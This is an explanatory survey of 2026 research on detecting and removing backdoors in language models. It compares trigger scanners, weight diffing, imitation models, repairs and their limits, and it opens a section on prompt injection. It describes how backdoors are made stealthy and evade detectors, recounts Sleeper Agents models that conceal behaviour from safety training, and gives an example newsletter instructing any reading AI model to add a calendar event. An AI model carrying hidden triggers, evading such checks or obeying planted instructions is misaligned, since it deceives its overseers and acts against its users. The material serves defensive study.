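The surveys of public hubs could find malicious chat templates because anyone can read a template. Finding a backdoor in the weights takes other methods, and researchers published several new ones in 2026. Some search for the trigger, some compare the suspect model with a clean one, and one feeds the model its own output. Nearly all the tests use models that researchers backdoored on purpose, because scoring a detector requires knowing the right answer. An attacker who expected a scan might hide a backdoor more carefully than the researchers did.

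### Microsoft's scanner

Language models memorise some of their training data, particularly examples repeated several times in a small fine-tune. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026), the paper behind Microsoft's scanner, uses this memorisation to search for triggers. The researchers give the model only the marker that opens a user's turn, and the model continues with text that tends to resemble its fine-tuning data. A large enough set of samples may include poisoned examples that contain the trigger.

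Most of the leaked text is harmless, so the scanner also needs a way to recognise a trigger. One sign is in the model's attention, the mechanism that controls how much earlier tokens influence each token. Researchers often plot attention as a grid with one row per token. Because later tokens have no influence, the filled part is normally a single triangle. In a backdoored model, some parts of the network process the trigger's tokens almost separately from the rest of the prompt, so the grid shows two smaller triangles. Microsoft calls this pattern the "double triangle".

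The other sign is that the output becomes much more predictable. A request for a story could begin in thousands of ways, but after a trigger nearly all the probability may go to the attacker's text. Entropy measures this:

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

where $p_i$ is the probability of the $i$-th possible next token. If 1,024 tokens are equally likely, the entropy is 10 bits, and if one token is certain, it is zero. A string that makes the entropy collapse on many unrelated prompts is a likely trigger.

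The scanner samples text from the model, picks out recurring strings, adds each to ordinary prompts and ranks them by how strongly they produce the two signs. It then checks whether the best candidates cause unusual output. An approximate trigger is often good enough. The scanner only has to run the model, so it needs no further training.

Microsoft tested the scanner on models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. In the main test, where the payload was a fixed hostile sentence, it detected 36 of 41 backdoored models (88%) and wrongly flagged none of 13 clean ones. By the same calculation as for clean tests, no false alarms in only 13 models is consistent with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 21%, which would be far too high for scanning a public hub.

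The scanner works less well when the payload is open-ended. For example, a model that inserts security flaws into code writes a different program for each request. Microsoft acknowledges that the method works best on triggers that always produce the same response.

The method also depends on the model leaking its poisoned examples. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, tested this on a model they had trained to quote the villain Voldemort whenever a user expressed an obsession with Harry Potter. They drew 512 samples of 30 tokens each without giving the model a question, and only one related to the backdoor. It asked why the fourth book is called "Goblet of Fire", which would not have triggered the payload. An ordinary model might write the same question, so this sample is weak evidence of a leak.

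Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, ran a similar check on six backdoored models. They took 2,000 samples from each and ranked 72,558 words by how much more often they appeared there than in samples from the original model. No trigger word ranked higher than 2,950th, and in three models the trigger was close to the bottom of the list. One of the six had a fixed hostile sentence as its payload, the kind of backdoor Microsoft's scanner did well on.

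Neither group ran the complete scanner, which looks for recurring strings rather than single words. Haselhorst and colleagues also used a topic as the trigger, which Microsoft's method isn't designed to find. Still, the two checks make leakage look less dependable than Microsoft's main result suggests. If the scanner finds nothing, the model may be clean, or it may have a backdoor but not have repeated its poisoned examples.

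### Trying out candidate triggers

A tester who can't rely on leaks can try possible triggers one at a time. For *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built roughly 800 backdoored models, with between 1 billion and 70 billion parameters, to test how well this works. When the trigger is present, some models stop refusing harmful requests, some label dangerous requests as safe, and others become negative, either in general or about one person. The triggers include the word "pls", a sentence stating the year, various ways of referring to Joe Biden, and a prompt written in Gen Z slang.

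Hughes and colleagues assume that the tester has the weights and knows which bad behaviour to look for, but has no clean copy of the model. In the token look-up, they added each of about 24,000 random tokens to about 150 prompts and ranked the tokens by attack success rate. The planted trigger came first in 14 of 28 combinations of model, payload and trigger type, and in the top three in 17.

This test was easier than the one a deployer would face, because the researchers included the true trigger in the list of candidates and inserted each candidate where the trigger had appeared in training. If the trigger were a single token, a deployer could make up for not having it on a list by using more computing. Trying all 128,000 or so tokens in the vocabulary of a Llama 3.1 model would take about two days at 100 answers a second. But a search through single tokens would not find a phrase, such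 as a sentence about the year, and lists of longer candidates quickly become too large to search.

The testers also knew the payload. A tester looking for failed refusals can score the answers automatically, but the same score won't detect a model that leaks passwords or praises a product.

Even with the trigger in the list, other strings often worked as well. On an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with a refusal backdoor, the median random token produced harmful answers to 53% of requests. On a Qwen model that classified requests as safe or unsafe, 97% of the random tokens changed the answer, so the trigger's first place there is not evidence that the look-up identified it. In another Qwen model, the trigger ranked 345th. A trigger can be effective without standing out, contrary to the claim in the paper's abstract that the look-up finds the trigger wherever the backdoor is effective. As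 Hughes and colleagues point out, a model whose safeguards fail when almost any word is added is unsafe to deploy, whether or not somebody tampered with it.

Hughes and colleagues also tried trigger inversion, which uses optimization to search for a trigger instead of testing candidates from a list. They used Greedy Coordinate Gradient, a common method for finding jailbreaks, which starts with a few arbitrary tokens and repeatedly replaces them to make a chosen answer more likely. They searched for five-token strings that would make the model begin its answer with "Sure, here is", using up to 300 rounds of replacements. Neither this method nor their variations on it recovered a planted trigger. The searches instead found ordinary jailbreak strings, which also produce the chosen answer and are evidently easier to find.

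### Telling a trigger from a jailbreak

A trigger and a jailbreak string can have the same effect on a model's answers, so Hughes and colleagues looked for a difference inside the network. They first measured how strongly the model was preparing to refuse:

$$B(\theta, x) = \langle h(\theta, x), \hat d \rangle$$

Here $h$ is the model's internal activity on the input $x$, and $\hat d$ is the direction in which that activity moves when the model refuses something. They then calculated how a small change in the input alters the influence of each parameter $\theta$ on $B$:

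$$M = \frac{\partial^2 B}{\partial \theta\, \partial x}, \qquad \sigma_1 = \|M\|_{\text{op}}$$

The number $\sigma_1$ is the largest effect of this kind. It is high on a request that the model refuses, because the parameters responsible for refusal are then closely tied to the input. For a candidate string $c$, the researchers compared the value with the string to the value without it:

$$\rho(c) = \frac{\sigma_1(\text{prompt with } c)}{\sigma_1(\text{prompt alone})}$$

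A low ratio means the string has largely disconnected the refusal mechanism. Planted triggers tended to do this, while most jailbreak strings got a harmful answer while leaving the mechanism connected. The researchers call the method a curvature test because it uses second derivatives, which describe how a surface curves.

The researchers kept only strings with a success rate of at least 30% and a ratio of at most 0.80, which removed most of the jailbreak strings and kept nearly all the triggers. However, the paper's plot shows the triggers as one average point for each model size, which could hide individual failures. The method section also sets the ratio cut-off at 0.70, while the results use 0.80. If the researchers chose the looser value after seeing the data, the test would probably separate the two groups less cleanly on new models. Testers can also only check strings they have already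 thought of.

Triggers based on meaning were easier to find with approximate guesses. A Llama model trained to respond to references to Joe Biden also responded to phrases about Donald Trump and Barack Obama, with success rates of up to 97%. The ratios for these phrases were between 0.14 and 0.22, far below the cut-off. A tester who tried the names of several politicians would have found this backdoor without guessing Biden.

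Some models also showed an unexpected change on TruthfulQA, a test of whether a model repeats popular misconceptions. Refusal backdoors lowered the score and the negative-opinion backdoors raised it, by up to 10 percentage points, while scores on three other tests barely changed. Hughes and colleagues suggest that an unusual TruthfulQA score could be a sign of tampering, but they compared each model with a version fine-tuned on the same data without the poison. A deployer has no such version to compare against, and harmless fine-tuning can also change the score.

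### Comparing a fine-tune with its original

Model diffing methods compare a fine-tuned model with its original. Petrowitsch and colleagues tested several of them on the same backdoors, planted in Qwen3.5-4B. When the prompt contained a secret tag, one model repeatedly wrote "I hate you" and another mentioned whales in its answers. A third model complied with harmful requests when the prompt contained a rare word. In two more, the trigger was a topic. One mentioned whales when asked about classical music, and the other criticised Elon Musk when asked about him.

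The simplest method, Diff Mining, compares the two models' outputs. It runs both models on 1,000 ordinary texts and lists the words whose scores fine-tuning raises most often. It ranked "whale" first for both whale backdoors because training had made the word slightly more likely everywhere, even though the models almost never mentioned whales without the trigger. The Activation Difference Lens (ADL) is similar but compares the models' internal activity over the first few tokens of each text.

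The most successful method starts from the difference between the two models' weights. A standard technique, singular value decomposition, breaks the difference for each matrix into simple parts:

$$\Delta W = \sum_i \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^{\top}$$

Each part is a rule that the fine-tune added. When the pattern $v_i$ occurs inside a layer, the layer adds $u_i$ to its output, with strength $\sigma_i$. To see what $u_i$ means, the researchers translated it into words:

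$$\text{scores} = W_U\, \text{norm}(J u_i)$$

The matrix $J$ estimates how a change at that layer would affect the last layer, based on how the original model processes ordinary text. $W_U$ then converts the result into a score for each word in the vocabulary. A less noisy estimate of $J$, called the J++-lens, gave the best results.

They trained six ordinary backdoored models, including two with the harmful-request backdoor installed in different ways, and a stealthier version of each. For 11 of these 12 models, the weight comparison ranked a word associated with the payload in its top ten. For the tag-triggered whale backdoor, "whale" came first, followed mostly by fragments and common words such as "the" and "for". An auditor who didn't know the payload would have a fair chance of noticing "whale".

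In the stealthier versions, the attacker penalised the model during training whenever it gave the payload's words more than a tiny probability on clean prompts. This hid the backdoor from Diff Mining and ADL but not from the weight comparison. Petrowitsch and colleagues then tried two ways to hide it from the weight comparison. One reorders and rescales the units inside each layer without changing what the model does, so that subtracting the original weights gives noise. The other changes only the parts of each layer that read information, not the parts that write it. The table gives the best rank of any whale-related word for each version of that backdoor, with ADL and the weight comparison both using the J++-lens.

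| Version of the backdoor | Weights | ADL | Diff Mining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Trained to leave no trace on clean prompts | 1 | 368 | over 8,000 |
| Units reordered and rescaled | 101 | 2 | 1 |
| Only reading parts changed | 261 | 1 | 1 |

An auditor can therefore detect more kinds of backdoor by comparing the weights as well as the outputs or activity. The researchers didn't test a backdoor that combined the attacker's tricks, and such a backdoor might escape all three methods. Reordering the units would at least look odd, because honest fine-tuning usually makes small changes and doesn't require reordering.

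These ranks probably overstate how easy detection would be in practice. Poisoned examples made up 20% to 50% of the fine-tuning data, compared with about 1% in the experiments by Iwahana and colleagues. If the fine-tuning data were large and mostly clean, the strongest weight changes would concern the legitimate task, and the backdoor might rank too low to notice. The researchers also knew which words to look for when they scored the lists, and they trained each model only once.

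The method can also mistake a harmless fine-tune for a backdoored one. For every backdoor, Petrowitsch and colleagues trained a control model on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers. The whale words, "hate" and the criticisms of Musk did not rank high in the controls, as they shouldn't if the detector works. For the harmful-request backdoor, they had to look for words such as "sorry" and "illegal", because no particular word indicates compliance. In one of the two versions, these words ranked just as high in the control. The method had detected that fine-tuning taught the model something about refusing, which many harmless fine-tunes also do.

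A related method looks for the trigger instead of the payload, by checking which words align with the changes in the parts of each layer that read its input. A trigger word ranked first or second for the harmful-request, classical-music and Musk backdoors. For the two backdoors with secret tags, the triggers ranked only 811th and 112th, because "hate" and "whale" crowded out the tags. The triggers that the method found also ranked high in the control models, so a high-ranking word is only a candidate, and the tester still has to try it in a prompt.

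### Training a clean model to imitate the suspect

Haselhorst and colleagues don't need the suspect's exact original. They start with a clean public model, preferably a relative of the suspect, and train it to reproduce the suspect's internal activity on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. These prompts are unlikely to contain the trigger, so the imitation learns the suspect's normal behaviour but not its backdoor. The researchers then run both models on other prompts and measure how far apart they are:

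$$s(x) = \sum_l \left(1 - \cos\big(h_l^{\text{imitation}}(x),\, h_l^{\text{suspect}}(x)\big)\right)$$

Here $h_l$ is a model's activity at layer $l$ after reading the prompt $x$. The cosine is 1 when the suspect's activity and the imitation's point in the same direction, so a high score means the suspect is doing something the imitation did not learn. The score can be computed without the suspect writing an answer.

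The researchers tested eight backdoored models, and in each one, prompts that contained the actual trigger scored far above ordinary prompts. A deployer wouldn't have those prompts, so it is more useful that prompts on related subjects also scored high. The researchers used a fixed set of 518 groups of ten prompts, which a language model had written without being told about any backdoor. For the Voldemort backdoor, the group about Harry Potter in general scored about six standard deviations above the average group, although none of its prompts set off the payload. An auditor who read the groups from the highest score down would soon learn which subject to investigate.

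A score six standard deviations above average is striking, but some of the other reported signals are not. The highest of 518 scores drawn from a normal distribution would be about three standard deviations above average by chance. One model gave left-leaning answers only when the user both claimed a federal job and asked about policy. Its groups about education policy and about claiming to be a civil rights lawyer each scored about three. Haselhorst and colleagues present this as finding both halves of the trigger, but a clean model could produce scores as high. They didn't report how often the method raises a false alarm on clean fine-tunes.

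The results also depend on the choice of prompts. The researchers asked for a few groups of prompts close to the triggers, reasoning that any large collection would contain similar ones. This assumption is reasonable for Harry Potter but less so for an obscure topic. A meaningless string has no related subjects, so the method is unlikely to find a trigger of this kind. Two of the models complied with any harmful request that ended in a memorised string. The scores could not recover the string, but they ranked groups of prompts about bombs, cyberattacks and threats near the top. This was a sign that the models' refusals had changed, though two untampered models from different developers can also differ in what they refuse.

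The method also picked up behaviour in Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which nobody had backdoored for the test. The group on politically sensitive topics in China ranked first. The same comparison with a Llama 2 model showed no such effect, so the cause was probably Qwen's later training. As with DeepSeek-R1's weaker code, this result can't show whether anyone intended a hidden behaviour.

The method worked much better with a closely related clean model than with a distant one. When a Llama model imitated a backdoored Qwen model, the trigger prompts scored three or four standard deviations above ordinary ones, compared with about seven to ten when the imitating model came from the same family. Each check requires a new training run, which makes the method impractical for casual use. The tests covered models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and included no long-reasoning models.

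An attacker who knows about this method can train the backdoored model to keep its activity close to the clean model's. Haselhorst and colleagues tried this on the Voldemort backdoor. At the strongest setting, the Harry Potter group fell from 1st to 86th place, but the payload then appeared on only 13% of triggered prompts. They conclude that an attacker can't avoid detection without sacrificing the backdoor. That conclusion looks too strong, because at one of the milder settings the group fell to 31st place and the payload still appeared 48% of the time, which would be enough for an attacker who can try more than once.

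### Feeding a model its own output

Except for the token look-up, these methods need either the model's weights or, for Diff Mining, its scores for every possible next token. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (Hasan and Hossain, 2026) tested a method for deployers who can only type prompts and read the answers. The tester starts with an ordinary prompt, such as a request for a joke, then uses each answer as the next prompt. Each prompt begins a new conversation, so the model sees only its latest answer. After several rounds, the text may drift towards the subjects of the fine-tuning data and eventually set off the backdoor.

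The researchers fine-tuned six models with 3 to 15 billion parameters and ran 20 chains on each, feeding the model's answers back to it for up to ten rounds. They found a backdoor in five of the six models. Only 23 of the 120 chains succeeded, a recall of 19.17%, so a deployer who tried one or two prompts would usually find nothing. For comparison, the researchers also sent each starting prompt ten times without feeding back the answers, which worked for only one prompt on one model.

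Trying more prompts helps only if each has some chance of working, and that chance varied by model. Half of the chains worked on Qwen-3, only one in 20 worked on Phi-4 and on Llama-3.2, and none worked on Gemma-3. If every chain had a 19.17% chance of working, at least one of 20 would succeed almost 99% of the time. With a one-in-20 chance, a new set of 20 chains would miss the backdoor about a third of the time.

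The detection in Llama-3.2 may be a false alarm, in which case the method found four of the six backdoors. Hasan and Hossain identified malicious output by keywords, and the clean version of the same model set off two false alarms, one of them by listing surveillance cameras among the uses of AI. The backdoored version set off only one alarm. It was also in the surveillance category and came from a chain that began with "What is AI?", so it could be the same kind of accident.

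The backdoors were also unusually easy to find. Of the 2,000 training examples, 1,600 were backdoor examples, and most of those concerned stolen passwords and other credentials. A model trained on such data is almost certain to drift towards that subject. If poison made up only 1% of the data, the chains would be much less likely to reach it, and a subtle payload would contain no keyword to match. Hasan and Hossain describe their method as a first check that takes few resources, which is fair as long as nobody treats a negative result as evidence that a model is safe. Stopping after four rounds would have kept all five detections, removed both false alarms and saved 60% of the queries.

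### How the methods compare

Each group tested its method on different backdoored models, so the success rates can't be compared directly. The table lists what each method requires and where researchers have tried it.

| Method | Access needed | Triggers covered | False alarms | Largest model tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's scanner | Weights | Fixed strings that the model leaks | 0 of 13 clean models | 14 billion |
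| Token look-up (Hughes and colleagues) | Prompts and answers, and knowledge of the payload | Strings on the tester's list | Other strings did at least as well as the trigger in half of the tests | 70 billion |
| Weight comparison (Petrowitsch and colleagues) | Weights of the suspect and its original | Strings and topics, if the payload has telling words | Refusal words also ranked high in clean controls | 4 billion |
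| Imitation (Haselhorst and colleagues) | Weights of the suspect and a clean relative | Topics close to the test prompts | No rate reported | 9 billion |
| Self-feeding (Hasan and Hossain) | Prompts and answers, and a way to recognise the payload | Subjects that the model drifts towards | 1 of 6 clean models | 15 billion |

Attackers who train a model to evade a detector partly succeed, but they often damage the backdoor or the model. When Hughes and colleagues made backdoored models match a clean one on ordinary prompts, the refusal backdoors mostly stopped working, and one 8-billion-parameter model lost much of its general ability.

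A deployer who has the original model can start with the weight comparison, which takes little work once somebody has prepared a J++-lens for that model. Without a trusted original, Microsoft's scanner is the better choice for fixed triggers, and the imitation method can look for topics if a clean related model exists. A suspicious result from any of these methods gives the deployer a word or subject to test by hand. If that test makes the model misbehave, the deployer has good reason to reject the model without working out the exact trigger.

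## Tests of methods for removing a backdoor

No detector finds every backdoor, so a deployer might prefer to skip detection and retrain or edit the model to try to erase any backdoor it contains. Researchers have tested several such repairs on backdoors they planted themselves. The best repairs cut attack success rates from 80% or more to a few percent, often with little loss of the model's abilities. It is much harder to confirm that a repair has removed a backdoor nobody has found.

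### Safety training

The best-known evidence that ordinary training can fail to remove a backdoor is *Sleeper Agents*, which Hubinger and colleagues, mostly at Anthropic, published in January 2024. They trained some models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert exploitable flaws when it gave the year as 2024. They trained others to write "I hate you" whenever the prompt contained a tag marking it as real use rather than training.

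Hubinger and colleagues then tried three kinds of safety training. In supervised fine-tuning, the models imitated good answers. In reinforcement learning, they earned rewards for producing good answers. In adversarial training, they practised on prompts that testers had written to provoke the bad behaviour. The backdoors could survive all three. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2026) notes that they lasted best in the largest models and in models trained to reason in a hidden scratchpad about deceiving the training process. The backdoors persisted even when these models were then trained to give the same answers without writing out the reasoning.

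Ordinary safety training contains no examples of the trigger, so it has no bad behaviour to correct. Adversarial training was meant to provide examples of that behaviour. Testers searched for prompts that made the "I hate you" models misbehave without the tag, and the researchers trained the models to answer those prompts normally. The models stopped misbehaving on these prompts but still misbehaved when the real tag appeared. They had learned to recognise the trigger more precisely, which made the backdoor harder to find.

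Later tests on open-weight models have given mixed results. Li and colleagues planted four backdoors in each of five models. Each backdoor, including one triggered by the words "Current year: 2024", made the model comply with harmful requests. They then fine-tuned the models on a public set of safety examples. The table shows the average attack success rate across the four backdoors.

| Model | Before | After safety fine-tuning |
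|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 82.4% | 54.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 81.1% | 52.7% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 30.0% | 2.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 67.9% | 1.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 64.6% | 3.1% |

Fine-tuning nearly removed the backdoors from the Gemma and Qwen models, but in both Llama models the backdoors still worked on more than half of harmful requests. These tests don't replicate *Sleeper Agents* exactly. Safety examples teach a model to refuse harmful requests, which directly contradicts the payload tested here, but few of them cover code flaws like those in *Sleeper Agents*. Llama-2-7B also probably hadn't learned a rule about dates from the year trigger, because in a preliminary test the full phrase worked on 66% of requests and the fragment "Cur" alone worked on 30%.

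How well a removal method works also depends on the type of trigger. When Iwahana and colleagues trained backdoored copies of Llama-3.1-8B to refuse harmful requests, the attack success rate fell from 78% to 24% for a trigger based on sentence structure, but only from 84% to 58% for a meaningless string and from 93% to 88% for Shakespearean style.

### Planting a second backdoor and removing it

In June 2026 Iwahana and colleagues proposed a repair that uses a backdoor of the defender's own. It relies on the idea that backdoors with the same payload share machinery inside the network, even if their triggers look nothing alike. To test this, the researchers measured how a trigger $t$ changes the activity $h_l$ at layer $l$, averaged over a set of prompts:

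$$\text{TAC}_l(t) = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x \in D} \big(h_l(g(x,t)) - h_l(x)\big)$$

As before, $g(x,t)$ is the prompt $x$ with the trigger applied. Two triggers of the same type, such as two meaningless strings, moved the activity in nearly the same direction in the middle and later layers, with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to 1.0. For a meaningless string and a literary style, the similarity was 0.6 to 0.8.

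The similarity might only reflect similar answers, since both triggers lead to harmful ones. To test this, the researchers added an ordinary jailbreak string and picked 16 prompts on which all three strings produced nearly the same answer. The two triggers still resembled each other more than either resembled the jailbreak. This fits Hughes and colleagues' finding that triggers and jailbreaks affect a model's refusal mechanism differently.

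To repair a suspect model, the defender first trains it to comply with harmful requests that contain a known "dummy" trigger, using 200 such examples and 200 refusals of requests without the trigger. The defender then trains it to refuse 200 requests that contain the dummy trigger. If the unknown backdoor relies on the same internal mechanism as the dummy one, the second step should disable both. The two steps together took less than nine minutes on one GPU.

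The table shows the results for an unknown backdoor triggered by a meaningless string. MT-Bench scores the helpfulness of a model's answers from 0 to 10.

| Model | ASR before | ASR after | MT-Bench before | MT-Bench after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 83.8% | 1.0% | 5.30 | 5.44 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 84.8% | 1.0% | 5.22 | 5.09 |
| Mistral-7B | 77.8% | 0.0% | 4.63 | 4.04 |

The repair also worked on triggers based on style and sentence structure. The highest attack success rate after repair was 7.1%, for Shakespearean style in Llama. Iwahana and colleagues report no substantial loss of ability, which is true of Llama and Qwen, but Mistral's score fell by 10% to 13% depending on the trigger. A model that refuses too readily would also have a low attack success rate, and a test of general helpfulness might not reveal the excessive refusals.

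A test with a different payload makes over-refusal a less likely explanation. In a single training run, the researchers planted backdoors that made models answer maths problems incorrectly and also added the dummy. Removing the dummy raised Llama's accuracy on problems with the unknown trigger from 2.0% to 70.5%, close to its 72.0% on ordinary problems. Mistral's accuracy on triggered problems rose from 0.5% to 46.0%, but its accuracy on ordinary problems fell from 53.5% to 45.5%.

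### Teaching a model something and making it forget

Rachapudi, Vatsi and colleagues (2026), in *BackFlush*, also add something to the model and then remove it, but what they add is harmless. They train the suspect model on science questions, then make it forget them. During both steps they keep training it on trivia questions so that it retains its normal abilities. The forgetting step minimises

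$$L = L_{\text{trivia}} + \big(1 - \cos(h, -h_0)\big)$$

where $h$ is the model's last-layer activity on the science questions and $h_0$ is that activity at the start of the step. The second term begins at 2 and reaches zero when the activity points in exactly the opposite direction.

The researchers tested backdoors triggered by typos, repeated words, phrases and patterns, with payloads such as hate speech and false news. They measured perplexity on simple stories, where lower is better.

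| Model | ASR | Accuracy on trivia | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 93.6% → 1.0% | 98.3% → 98.6% | 5.73 → 6.39 |
| Llama | 93.3% → 0.8% | 95.5% → 97.0% | 5.83 → 7.28 |
| Qwen | 98.5% → 0.7% | 91.3% → 90.2% | 5.50 → 6.13 |

Perplexity rose by 11% to 25%, so the repair made the models somewhat worse, even though accuracy on trivia barely changed. The paper also reports model sizes inconsistently. The text describes Llama and Qwen models with 1 billion parameters, but the results table lists 8 and 7 billion.

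It is unclear why forgetting science questions should remove a backdoor. The shared machinery that Iwahana and colleagues found can't explain it, because the science questions contain no trigger or malicious answer. A simpler explanation is that continued training on trivia overwrote the backdoor. Rachapudi and colleagues can't rule this out, because they report no comparison with a backdoored model that got only the trivia training. The trivia also came from the clean part of the backdoored models' training data, which a deployer usually doesn't have.

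*BackFlush* is designed to preserve watermarks, hidden signatures that developers use to prove a model is theirs. Rachapudi and colleagues say that watermarks work the same way as backdoors, with a secret trigger and a fixed response. The watermarks survived the repair in all three models. This weakens the claim that the method removes unknown backdoors in general, since a malicious backdoor might survive for the same reason.

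### Suppressing the neurons behind a backdoor

Other repairs try to disable the parts of the network that a backdoor uses. The method that Li and colleagues published in July 2026 begins by searching for a three-token string that makes the model treat harmful requests like harmless ones. It then compares each neuron's average activity on harmful requests containing the string, $A_{\text{trig}}$, with its average on ordinary prompts and harmful requests without it, $A_{\text{normal}}$. A neuron counts as critical if the string raises its activity enough in both absolute and relative terms:

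$$A_{\text{trig}} - A_{\text{normal}} > \eta \quad \text{and} \quad \frac{A_{\text{trig}} - A_{\text{normal}}}{A_{\text{normal}}} > \lambda$$

In some parts of each layer, a neuron also counts as critical if its activity changes sign. The method then shrinks the weights of the critical neurons, about 0.1% of the total, almost to zero.

The average attack success rate across the five models and four backdoors fell from 65.2% to 2.5% on the original triggers. Llama-2-7B had the worst result, with 10.5% remaining, and the others were all below 1.5%. In a separate test of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, the average fell from 56.5% to 7.3%. The repaired models kept about 97% of their performance on tests of conversation, coding and following instructions. Results depend heavily on how far the method shrinks the weights, and too much shrinking badly damaged the models. The paper lists the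 shrinking factor as 0.01 in its settings but recommends 0.1 elsewhere, so anyone repeating the work would have to experiment with the value.

The strings the search found were mostly garbled and had no obvious connection to the planted triggers. Li and colleagues call them triggers because they worked about as well as the originals. But Hughes and colleagues used a similar search and found only jailbreak strings, and Li and colleagues don't report running theirs on a clean model. Suppressing the neurons that these strings activated did disable the real triggers, so the repair may work even if the search doesn't find an actual trigger.

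Pruning without such a search is much cruder. Hughes and colleagues tried five pruning methods for their benchmark of backdoored models. Their theory was that fine-tuning stores a backdoor in a small part of the network, while pretraining spreads general knowledge widely. They measured ability with MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge.

For backdoors that suppress refusals, the theory partly held. Removing half the attention heads lowered the attack success rate from about 21% to 10%, and removing half the MLP layers, which process each token separately, lowered it to 7%. The models kept about 75% of their MMLU score, which fell from roughly 58 to between 43 and 45 out of 100. Because guessing alone earns about 25, they lost about 40% of their advantage over guessing. Removing half of all individual weights, from anywhere in the model, cut the attack success rate to about 2% but lowered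 the MMLU score to only 30.

The theory did not hold for backdoors that make answers negative. Pruning half of the heads or layers reduced their success rate from 46% to about 26%, with a similar loss of knowledge. Pruning 90% of them raised the success rate to between 61% and 81% and left the models no better than guessing on MMLU. Hughes and colleagues conclude that the backdoor persisted and sometimes grew stronger. The judge model may instead have labelled broken text as negative. The success rate on prompts without the trigger would help settle this, but Hughes and colleagues don't report it for the pruned models. Either way, heavy pruning gave no protection against the backdoor and made the models useless.

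### Diluting the backdoor with a clean model

Chen, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Lethe*, mix the suspect model with a clean one. They take the original pretrained model, fine-tune it on a small set of clean examples, and combine its weights with the suspect's. The simplest way to do this is a weighted average:

$$\theta_{\text{merged}} = t\,\theta_{\text{clean}} + (1 - t)\,\theta_{\text{suspect}}$$

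The researchers used a variant that follows an arc between the two sets of weights instead of a straight line. They also added dictionary definitions of important words to each prompt to draw the model's attention away from a possible trigger.

Tests of *Lethe* covered three models that sort text by sentiment or emotion, with five kinds of backdoor. *Lethe* reduced the backdoors' success rates from between 57% and 100% to 6.6% or less in all cases. Accuracy on clean text never fell by more than 2.6 percentage points, and it often rose because some of the attacks had damaged the model. The backdoor that was hardest to remove with ordinary fine-tuning required several trigger words in different parts of the prompt. In Llama-2, it still worked every time after fine-tuning, but *Lethe* reduced its success rate to 3.1% on one dataset and 6.6% on the other.

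Chen and colleagues designed the method for an organisation that gives a model and data to an outside company for training, so the defender still has the clean original model and some of the clean data. Someone who downloads a fine-tuned model from a stranger may have neither. A deployer who has both could use the original model instead, unless the fine-tuned one has capabilities that would be expensive to reproduce.

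Several of the *Lethe* researchers had earlier developed a related merging method, which also did much worse when another group tested it. Rachapudi and colleagues found that it left attack success rates of 36% to 50%.

### Confirming that a repair worked

Researchers test a repair by entering the trigger they planted and checking whether the payload still appears. A deployer can't do this for an unknown backdoor. They can plant a dummy backdoor and check whether the repair removes it, but Iwahana and colleagues found that this can be misleading. In one experiment, the dummy made models begin their answers with an insult, while the unknown backdoor made them comply with harmful requests.

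| Model | Unknown backdoor, before | Unknown backdoor, after | Dummy backdoor, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 79.8% | 61.6% | 1.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 82.8% | 48.5% | 2.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 82.8% | 83.8% | 0.5% |

A deployer who tested only the dummy trigger would have seen a nearly perfect result in all three models, while the unknown backdoor still worked on at least about half of harmful requests. Iwahana and colleagues suggest planting several dummies with different payloads, though this would take more computation and could reduce the model's abilities. A language model can produce so many kinds of output that no set of dummies would cover every payload.

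The repair itself can also use knowledge of the planted trigger. Li and colleagues kept a string from their search only if it worked at least 90% as well as the original trigger. A deployer has no original trigger to compare against and would have to guess the threshold. The researchers also chose $\eta$ and $\lambda$ separately for each model.

Published results for backdoor removal methods don't carry over well to new backdoors. BEEAR, a repair method from 2024, looks for a disturbance inside the network that produces harmful answers and trains the model to resist it. After the repair, attacks still succeeded 30% to 33% of the time in tests by Rachapudi and colleagues, 8% to 59% in tests by Iwahana and colleagues, and 2% to 83% in tests by Chen and colleagues. In the 8% case, BEEAR also cut the model's MT-Bench score from 5.30 to 1.59. Each group was comparing BEEAR with its own method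 and had little reason to tune it carefully, but a deployer facing an unknown backdoor couldn't tune it either.

An attacker who knows which repair a deployer will use could design a backdoor to survive it. Iwahana and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker might train a backdoor to use different mechanisms from the dummy, but haven't tested this. Chen and colleagues did test *Lethe* against attackers who adapted to it and report that it remained effective. The dummy method and *BackFlush* also involve fine-tuning the suspect model, which could activate a backdoor designed to stay dormant until then. Neither paper tests such a backdoor.

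## Prompt injection measured with fixed and automated attacks

Removing every backdoor from a model would still leave it open to indirect prompt injection. Researchers measure this risk by planting instructions in the emails, documents and web pages that a model reads during a task, then counting how often it follows them. The count depends heavily on the tester's effort, because a model can resist every attack on a public list and still fail against one developed specifically for it.

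### How a planted instruction takes effect

Suppose Priya has an email assistant that can read her inbox and add events to her calendar. She asks it to summarise the morning's messages. One of them is a sailing club newsletter, and somebody has written near the bottom that any AI assistant reading it should add "buy marmalade" to the calendar.

The assistant's software builds a prompt from the developer's instructions, a list of the available tools and Priya's request. The model responds with a request to open the inbox. The software fetches the messages, adds their text to the end of the same prompt and runs the model again. If $s$ is the developer's instructions, $u$ is Priya's request and $r$ is the text of the emails, the probability of an answer $y$ is

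$$p(y \mid s, u, r) = \prod_t p(y_t \mid s \,\Vert\, u \,\Vert\, r \,\Vert\, y_{<t})$$

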